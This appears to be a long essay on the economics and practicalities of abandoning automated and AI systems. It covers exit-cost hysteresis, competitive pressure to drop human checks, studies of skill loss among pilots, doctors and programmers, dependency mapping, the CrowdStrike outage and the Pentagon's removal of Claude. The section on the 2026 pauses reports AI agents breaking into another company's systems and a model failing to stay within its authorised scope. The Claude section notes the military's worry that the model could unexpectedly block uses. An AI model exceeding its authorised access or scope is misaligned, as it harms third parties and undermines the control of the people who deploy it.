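
The original £10m plays no part in the decision to leave, because the firm can't get it back.

| Yearly result of using the system | Firm without it | Firm that already has it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of £2m | Adopts | Keeps it |
| Gain of £0.5m | Stays out | Keeps it |
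| Loss of £2m | Stays out | Keeps it |
| Loss of £4m | Stays out | Leaves |

When the system's yearly effect on a firm is between a gain of £1m and a loss of £3m, whether the firm uses it depends on the firm's history. For example, two otherwise identical insurers might have been founded at different times, the first when the system gained its users £2m a year and the second when it lost them £2m a year. The older firm already has the system and keeps it, while the younger firm employs clerks instead. Today's figures alone cannot explain this difference.

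Economists call this hysteresis, and neither firm is being foolish. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a similar case, where a firm keeps inferior equipment because replacing it would cost more than keeping it, and they see no market failure. However, the firm counts only its own costs. If the system loses the firm £2m a year and wrongly denies its customers another £5m, the firm still keeps it unless customers can recover that money from the firm.

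A firm needs much less reason to switch programs than to stop using one. If moving to a competitor's program costs £5m, the firm will switch for any gain above £0.5m a year. It could change suppliers several times without its losses ever approaching the £3m at which it would give the work back to people.

### What uncertainty adds

These thresholds assume that today's gain or loss will last for ever. Suppose instead that the firm is losing £4m a year, which would be enough to make it leave if the loss were permanent, but in a year an upgrade will either end the loss or double it, permanently and with equal probability. Leaving now costs £30m. If the firm waits, it loses £4m over the year and then has a 50% chance of paying £30m to leave, which comes to £19m on average, or about £17m in today's money. Waiting therefore costs less than leaving now, even though the expected loss is still £4m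 a year.

The same reasoning delays adoption, because a firm that waits may discover that a promising gain was temporary. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit showed that uncertainty raises both the gain a firm requires before it enters and the loss it tolerates before it leaves. The effect is significant even when the costs of entry and exit are small.

A version of his method shows how large the effect could be for this firm. Suppose the yearly result moves up and down at random with no trend, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of its change over a year, in millions of pounds. The two thresholds then lie at a distance *h* above and below a loss of £1m, the midpoint of the original pair, where

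*h* − tanh(*βh*) ÷ *β* = 2 and *β* = √(2 × 0.10) ÷ *σ*.

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, found on scientific calculators. As uncertainty disappears, *h* falls to 2 and the thresholds return to a £1m gain and a £3m loss. With *σ* at £1m, *h* is about 4.1, so the firm adopts only when the gain exceeds about £3.1m and leaves only when the loss exceeds about £5.1m. The gap between the thresholds is then more than twice as wide as it is without uncertainty.

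However, Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, finds that a firm may quickly abandon a research project with unpredictable results as its prospects decline. A company might therefore readily drop an experimental program but keep an equally disappointing one that already runs its payroll.

Competition can help explain why firms rush to adopt an uncertain technology even though Dixit's result implies that they should wait. Waiting is valuable only if the opportunity will still be there later, and a competitor may take it first.

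### The competitive trap

Two insurers must each decide whether to have staff check a claims program's decisions or let the program decide alone. The table gives invented yearly profits, with the first insurer's profit first.

| | Second insurer checks | Second insurer stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer checks | £10m, £10m | £5m, £12m |
| First insurer stops checking | £12m, £5m | £7m, £7m |

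If only one of two insurers stops checking, it can undercut its rival. If both stop, they pass most of the savings on to customers because they are competing, and both get complaints about errors. Each insurer makes more by stopping, whether its rival keeps checking (£12m instead of £10m) or stops too (£7m instead of £5m). In this prisoner's dilemma, both stop and make £7m each, although they would make £10m each if both kept checking.

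Both insurers would welcome a rule that made everyone check. A promise from the rival would not be enough, because each firm would profit most by undercutting a careful rival. But suppose lawsuits reduced the profit from being the only firm to stop checking to £9m. Each firm would then do best to stay careful if its rival did, and a believable promise could keep both checking. Executives in either situation might say they would slow down if their competitors did, so that statement alone is not enough to tell whether a promise would work.

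Repeated competition can also weaken the trap. Suppose a firm that stops checking gains £2m a year until its rival notices and stops too, and from then on earns £3m a year less than if both had kept checking. At a 10% discount rate, stopping loses the firm money overall if the rival would notice within nine years. Cooperation is much harder with dozens of competitors, or if nobody outside a firm can tell whether its staff read the files. The trap does not apply to a welfare agency without competitors. If such an agency stops checking, budget cuts are a likelier reason.

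*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same order of payoffs to individual users of AI, who can verify its output or accept nearly all of it by default. In what Hila calls delegation lock-in, people who would rather verify stop doing so because they cannot keep pace with the majority who have adopted the faster method.

In this variation on Arthur's model, a user's payoff from delegating is the quality of the results divided by the effort needed to get them, plus a benefit that grows with the number of other users. Past a certain level of use, quality falls because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose each new user adds 0.1 to the payoff by increasing that benefit and subtracts 0.05 by lowering quality. The payoff then rises by 0.05 with each new user, so delegating becomes more attractive to each person even though its results get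 worse.

Hila also describes two ways out of the trap. People who talk to each other can establish shared standards, which is easiest in a small group with a common aim, and institutions can change the payoffs with audits and penalties. A mixed outcome, in which a minority keeps verifying, is also possible. These results are theoretical, since Hila assumes the payoffs and has no data on how people behave. The model is also about individual users, so it can't show that firms are in such a trap.

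### The pauses of 2026

AI developers compete intensely, so their recent conduct offers a rough test of the competitive trap. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the trap well, since only a firm with a large lead can be careful alone without falling behind.

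OpenAI then held back without any binding agreement that its competitors would do the same. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had given up its general promise, but it also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

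Firms therefore do sometimes slow down alone, which a strict version of the trap rules out. The pauses fit the case of the insurer that faces lawsuits. A company whose agents attack another business can expect investigations and lost customers, so its carelessness becomes expensive. A fault that costs each of a million claimants £20 may never become expensive for the company responsible, because few claimants will notice it and fewer will sue.

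The test is also limited. A two-week pause costs much less than a two-year pause, and the companies' reasons for stopping are self-reported. The companies paused the training and release of models, whereas a firm that has already rebuilt its work around a system also faces exit costs and would probably find it harder to stop.

### How fast to adopt

If competition makes firms adopt automated systems faster than is good for society, a government could slow them down. Economists disagree about whether it should, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms.

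Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises productivity but may cause serious and partly irreversible damage. Because society learns about the danger over time, adopting the technology slowly at first limits the damage if it proves harmful, and adoption can speed up if it comes to look safe. In their model, faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption if the potential damage grows along with productivity. Firms that do not bear all of the damage will adopt too quickly.

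Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), objects that people learn little by waiting if harms appear only when a technology is in use. Faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner, so regulators can respond sooner. He adds that this argument is stronger when adoption is reversible.

Gans is surely right that some faults appear only in use, but the amount of use needed depends on how rare the fault is. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one example of a fault that affects one case in 1,000, an agency must examine about 3,000 cases. A reviewer who can properly check 40 a day would need 75 working days, so a trial in one office would be enough. For a fault that affects one case in a million, the agency would need to examine about 3 million cases, which would take 300 reviewers a year. Only rare faults require widespread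 use to find, and Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for going slowly is strongest when such a fault does irreversible harm.

Discovering a harm also helps only if somebody acts on it. If the firm with a £30m exit cost learned after five years that its system was losing £2m a year, it would still keep the system. If leaving cost £5m, it would withdraw, because its threshold would be a loss of £0.5m a year. An organisation that intends to learn about a system by using it therefore has good reason to pay for a working fallback before adopting it.

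## How people lose the skills needed to take the work back

A fallback works only if people can still do the job. In the earlier example, part of the £30m the firm would pay to leave its system goes on rebuilding lost skills, and spending more would do little to speed that up. How long it takes depends on which skills have faded and how easily they return. Researchers have some evidence about which skills fade, but much less about whether they come back.

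### Hard cases without the practice

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider industrial plant operators unreliable try to remove them, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and the operators no longer do the routine work that used to give them practice.

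Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes how operators lose several kinds of skill when a machine takes over their work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. An expert who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may perform like a novice when it fails. The job is also harder than usual at that point, because something has gone wrong with the process and the operator has to work out what.

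Operators lose knowledge as well as dexterity. People recall most easily what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time.

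Monitoring an automated plant is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training. The same reasoning implies that an unreliable system does less harm to skills, since its operators get plenty of practice. Her paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, and she did not measure how much skill operators had lost.

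### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots offer a good test of her argument because they still fly by hand for part of many flights. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a NASA simulator for several hours. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out and follows the route. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes.

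The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrivals, they strayed off course in 1 of 96 hand-flown attempts. They missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 10 of 96, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, which keeps a crew very busy, and missed their target speed in 14 of 64 attempts.

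Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to find their way by VOR, a network of radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had trained in this method, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
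| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment. They made mistakes because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, although the answer was on the chart in front of them.

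The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 pilots identified the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised such problems in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

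These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected manual control skills to decay, but the pilots had mostly kept theirs. They had trouble with diagnosis and with keeping track of a plan, which are the skills a person would need to take back a higher-level decision.

However, the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so some of these pilots may have made similar errors before they used a flight management computer. The researchers also couldn't compare them with pilots who had kept up VOR navigation, because nobody in the group had. The best support for real forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position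 declined significantly. That experiment had a baseline, though four months without flying differs from years of supervising a computer.

How attentively pilots supervise the automation may also affect how much skill they keep. Casner and colleagues asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer running, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, against 5% without it, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But inattentive people may both let their minds wander more and navigate worse, whatever equipment they use.

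### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Two recent studies of doctors did take measurements before the automation arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Software can now mark suspected polyps on the video as the doctor works. In one randomised trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion*, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

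Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

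In a Norwegian trial, by contrast, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors detected polyps at a significantly different rate after losing AI software than before they had it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

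| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less so |
| Procedures | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| Planned in advance | No | Yes |
| Randomised | No | No |
| When doctors worked unassisted | While using AI on other patients | After losing the software altogether |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |

The difference in timing could explain why the results differ. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, and may have grown used to waiting for the software to mark things. The Norwegian doctors knew that the software had been removed permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the software is removed. Their figures also average over a long final phase, in which experienced doctors did about 170 procedures each, so a drop in performance in the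 first few weeks could have gone unnoticed.

The two measures also cover different polyps. A laboratory has to confirm an adenoma, while the Norwegian doctors estimated a polyp's size during the procedure. More importantly, the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, and much of the software's benefit in the randomised trial came from small adenomas. Doctors who had stopped looking carefully for tiny polyps could have scored just as well on the Norwegian measure.

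Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the software. It did not improve their results while they had it, and some found its alerts disturbing. If they largely ignored it, they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were still learning. Their procedures in the final phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

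The Polish study also has limits, because it compared different patients before and after, and the season or the mix of cases may have changed. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that happened to have an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

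The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss either. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Given a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a rate after removal of between about 23% and 31%. The Polish estimate of 0.69, adjusted for patients' age and sex, is below the Norwegian interval, but much of its own interval (0.53 to 0.89) falls within it. Still, the Norwegian trial is more relevant to withdrawal because it tested what happens after the tool is removed. It gives some reason to think that experts who used a tool for several months can do without it.

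### Learning with an assistant

Most recent experiments on AI and skill involve people who are learning something new, so they don't test whether experts keep the skills they already have.

In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the assisted half did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without the assistant. The effect size, 0.738 standard deviations, means the average assisted developer did worse than roughly three-quarters of the unassisted ones. Those who handed the task over to the AI scored lowest.

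*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who did not. On one task, the ChatGPT users took an average of 5.9 minutes and the others 11.4. When then asked to recall a line of the code they had just submitted, 48% of the ChatGPT users and 85% of the others got it right. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line is only a rough sign of understanding, since good programmers often forget lines, but a program is harder to repair when its author doesn't know what is in it.

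The effect extends beyond programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up more often. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares the main experiments, puts the later loss at about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

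In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), by contrast, 211 students studied with or without an AI assistant and then took a supervised test without it. Those who had been allowed the assistant scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

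Because the participants chose how to use the AI, their results don't show that asking for explanations builds skill or that asking for answers destroys it. Keener students may simply ask for more explanations. Better evidence comes from an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse than students who had no AI, while a tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. The design of a tool can therefore make a large difference to how well students later perform. The same paper adds that none of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill, and most of the experiments followed people for a few weeks at most.

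In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, with AI help available only in the middle phase. Those who used the help solved more puzzles with it than they did alone afterwards. How well staff perform with a system is therefore a poor guide to how well they would perform if their employer switched it off.

### Developers unwilling to work without AI

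People may refuse to go back to manual work long before they become unable to do it. The evaluation group METR ran into this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. From August 2025, it paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

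This shows reluctance, but METR did not test whether anyone had lost skill. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and no doubt most could still program by hand. METR thinks they were reluctant mainly because they expected AI to save them a lot of time. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have made slow work less attractive.

Programmers' reluctance to work without AI can still make it expensive to take away. A company that did so might have to pay them more or lose them to a competitor, and a test of whether they can do the work would not measure either cost. Operators at one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of once had the opposite attitude, and managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them from switching the process to manual. Those operators had learned the job by hand and may have liked being good at it. Programmers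 who always work with AI have less chance to develop that pride, and skills that people avoid using will probably fade in time.

### A model of runaway dependence

If losing skill makes people delegate more, and delegating more costs them further skill, a small loss could grow into a collapse. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put this idea into two equations. Human capability *H* and the share of work that people delegate, *D*, both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time at the rate

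d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning. People learn only from the work they still do, represented by the factor (1 − *D*). They learn faster if they already know something (*H* + *ε*), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate *β* and increases with delegation.

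Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*),

where *K* is the capability of the AI. The part with *γ* makes people delegate more when the machine is better than they are, and less when it is worse. The part with *δ* stands for social pressure, and it only ever pushes delegation up. If enough people delegate already, the rest may follow even though the machine does the job worse than they would.

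As long as *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random variation between them. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85 and 0.16 when the AI reached 0.90. Park and colleagues use exam and coding scores to place GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, so many professions would have passed the danger point more than three years ago.

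The link to real data is the forgetting rate. If people delegate everything, *D* is 1 and the learning part disappears, which leaves d*H*/d*t* = −*βH*. Capability then declines exponentially:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0)*e*^(−*βt*).

In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of 21%. Park and colleagues treat this as a 21% loss of capability over 12 weeks, which gives *β* = −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 a week. Putting that value back into the formula gives *e*^(−0.24), or 0.79, which is the same 21% loss.

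The agreement is guaranteed and so says nothing about whether the model is right. A loss of 5% would have given *β* = 0.004 and a loss of 60% would have given 0.076, and the curve would have passed through either point just as neatly. Very different curves also pass through the one point that the study supplies:

| Assumed course of the loss | After 12 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decline, as in the model | 21% | 65% |
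| The same number of points lost every week | 21% | 91% |
| An early drop that then levels off | 21% | 21% |
| A lapse of attention that passes | 21% | 0% |

Choosing between them would require testing the same doctors several times. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one parameter to one measurement leaves no data to test the fit. They did the same in three other fields and are somewhat reassured that they could use the same equations in each, but a formula with one adjustable number can match one observation in any field.

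The inputs are also doubtful. The Polish doctors had not delegated everything, since the study consists of colonoscopies they did without AI. If they used AI for half their work and learned nothing from the other half, *β* would have to be twice as large. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill. This assumes that nearly all the pilots would once have passed, which nobody measured.

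Whether the loss is irreversible depends on how fast people relearn, and the colonoscopy and pilot studies provide no evidence on that. Park and colleagues say that recovery from complete dependence takes around 1 ÷ (*αε*), or 100 ÷ *α*, but that figure reflects only the pace at the very start. If people stop delegating, their learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with *D* = 0 shows that they get from nothing to half of full capability in about 4.6 ÷ *α*, more than twenty times faster than Park and colleagues' figure.

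Park and colleagues write that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. Recovery takes that long only if the learning rate, *α*, is very low. They fitted *α* = 0.013 to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, and if the unit is a year, reaching half of full capability would take about 350 years. Yet children learn school mathematics from almost nothing in about twelve years. With *α* at 0.5 a year, the same recovery would take nine years, well within a working life.

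The school scores provide a larger test, with 102 data points and only three parameters. The model fitted them well, using each country's internet use as a stand-in for delegation. But internet use rose alongside many other changes in schools and homes, and the scores fell gradually, so they don't test whether the model can account for a sudden collapse. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to test. The feedback between delegation and skill is plausible, and they have stated it precisely enough to be tested.

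### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

An individual who has forgotten a skill usually keeps part of it. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, recovery took 28 time units when people kept a good deal of residual ability, and 78 when an institution had lost nearly all of it. An institution loses a skill this completely when the people who have it retire and nobody else has learned it.

In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants, then monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning about their more reassuring result. Hand-flying skills last if pilots have once learned them thoroughly, so the result may not apply to future pilots whose training includes less hand-flying.

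The delay makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 40 of whom retire each year, and a junior takes ten years to become an expert. Employers automate juniors' routine work and cut junior hiring from 40 a year to 20. The number of experts stays the same for ten years, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming experts. It then falls by 20 a year. If employers notice in year 15, when 900 experts remain, and immediately return to hiring 40 juniors a year, the number still falls for another ten years, to 700. Employers could hire experts from one another in the meantime, but that would not add any to the profession.

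If the system does most of the work, fewer experts may be enough, and cutting the intake is sensible under normal conditions. The other 300 would be needed only if the profession had to work without the system. Automation can also make training faster, as the Contractor and Reyes result suggests, so 20 juniors might learn in six years what used to take ten years.

Economists disagree about whether AI has already reduced the hiring of juniors. In a paper published in August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing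 beginners' tasks first.

AI may not be the cause, because interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. The economists allowed for shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but a firm in trouble often stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, which hurts the young most whether or not the firm uses AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no detectable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. An average across workers of all ages could hide a fall among newcomers, who are a small part of the total, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

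Employment figures are not enough to predict how many experts there will be, because a company may hire as many juniors as before but let AI do the work they would have learned from. The trial with 52 developers suggests that some of those juniors would understand less than their predecessors did.

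## What breaks when a system is removed

Even if people can still do a system's work, switching it off may stop other software that relies on its output. Engineers call this reliance a dependency. To remove the system safely, they have to find these dependencies and provide a working replacement.

### Mapping dependencies

Suppose a welfare agency wants to stop using its document reader, a program that copies figures from photographs of payslips. Only the award calculator, which works out how much each claimant gets, uses those figures directly, so removing the reader looks like a small job. The agency's engineers check by listing what each program or service depends on.

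| Program or service | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Award calculator | Document reader, claims database |
| Benefit payments | Award calculator |
| Rent rebates | Award calculator |
| Free school meals | List of families who get rent rebates |
| Appeals | Claims database |

They then work through the list:

1. Cross out the document reader.
2. Cross out anything that needs an item already crossed out.
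3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new comes off the list.

The first pass removes the award calculator, the second removes benefit payments and rent rebates, and the third removes free school meals. Removing the document reader therefore stops three services, and only appeals continue. The school meals office may not know the document reader exists, because there are two other systems between them.

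A useful map also shows how long each service can run on old information. Suppose the agency can repeat last week's payments for a week, keep rebates going for a month and use the same school meals list until the end of term. Switching off the document reader for one day would then cause no visible trouble, and an engineer relying on that test would wrongly conclude that nobody needed it.

Crossing out items in this way assumes that the agency has no substitute for any of them. If ten clerks can each read 60 payslips a day, the award calculator can keep running without the document reader. But if 2,000 payslips arrive every day, the clerks will read only 30%, and somebody will have to choose which families wait.

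The hardest dependencies to find are inside other companies' products. The agency may buy a translation service without knowing that its supplier uses the same document reader. Engineers can look for hidden links by monitoring network traffic or by asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Neither method finds everything, because the agency's traffic won't show a component that runs on the supplier's own computers, and the supplier may not know what its own suppliers use. Even an incomplete list of dependencies is a necessary start for the exit plans that some regulators now require.

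### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Falcon ran on the same computers as an airline's booking software, and it worked at such a deep level of Windows that its fault stopped the whole machine. A map of where data goes would have shown no link between the two programs, because the booking software doesn't use Falcon's output. Engineers therefore need to map what can stop a program as well as what supplies its data.

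CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart each one and delete a file. If every machine had needed 15 minutes, the repair would have taken technicians more than two million hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and recovered more slowly than its competitors, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog.

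Falcon failed by accident and did not make high-level decisions. But an organisation that switched off a widely used system without a plan would similarly discover its dependencies all at once, while the people who could repair them were already busy.

### Fitting a substitute

Replacing a system can break existing work even if the new system is better. People who use a language model learn which instructions produce good results, and engineers write programs that expect its answers in a certain format.

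Suppose a document passes through five steps, and after months of adjustment the old model gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors at each step are independent, about 90% of documents (0.98⁵) come through correctly. A new model that follows instructions written for the old one might get each step right only 90% of the time, which would reduce the share of correct documents to about 59% (0.9⁵). Engineers can probably recover most of the loss by rewriting the instructions, but they have to rewrite and test them for every workflow.

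Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that replacing one AI model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer.

Some organisations must also recertify a system after changing it. For example, officials must approve a military system as secure before it can run on a classified network, and their approval applies to the version they examined. A new model may handle secret data differently or give an attacker a new way in, so officials may have to repeat some or all of the checks.

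### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department faced all these problems during a war, when it removed Anthropic's Claude models from its systems. Claude was the first AI model approved for the department's classified networks, Reuters reported in an article carried by Military Times. In early March, Anthropic was still the only company with a model running on those networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

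The two sides disagreed over the terms of use. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 and demanded in September that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

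The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. A senior official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that many cases would fall into a grey area, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

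The disagreement was more serious because the Pentagon had no second model on its classified networks. With a second one, a refusal by Claude would often have been only an inconvenience. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute.

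### The order to remove it

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

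News reports date the designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, and the formal notice followed in March. Anthropic's petition dates the notice to 4 March, Reuters to 3 March, and CBS News to 5 March, the day the Pentagon announced that it had notified the company. The three March dates probably refer to the same notice.

There were also two deadlines for removing Anthropic's products. Hegseth's announcement gave the department six months, until 27 August. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then signed a memo on 6 March that gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove the products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in their work for the department.

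Only Davies could grant an exemption. CBS News reports that she would consider one for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", and that the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The exemption was a sensible precaution in wartime, but it gave units that had let every alternative lapse a strong case for keeping Claude and ruled out any unit that had kept a working fallback.

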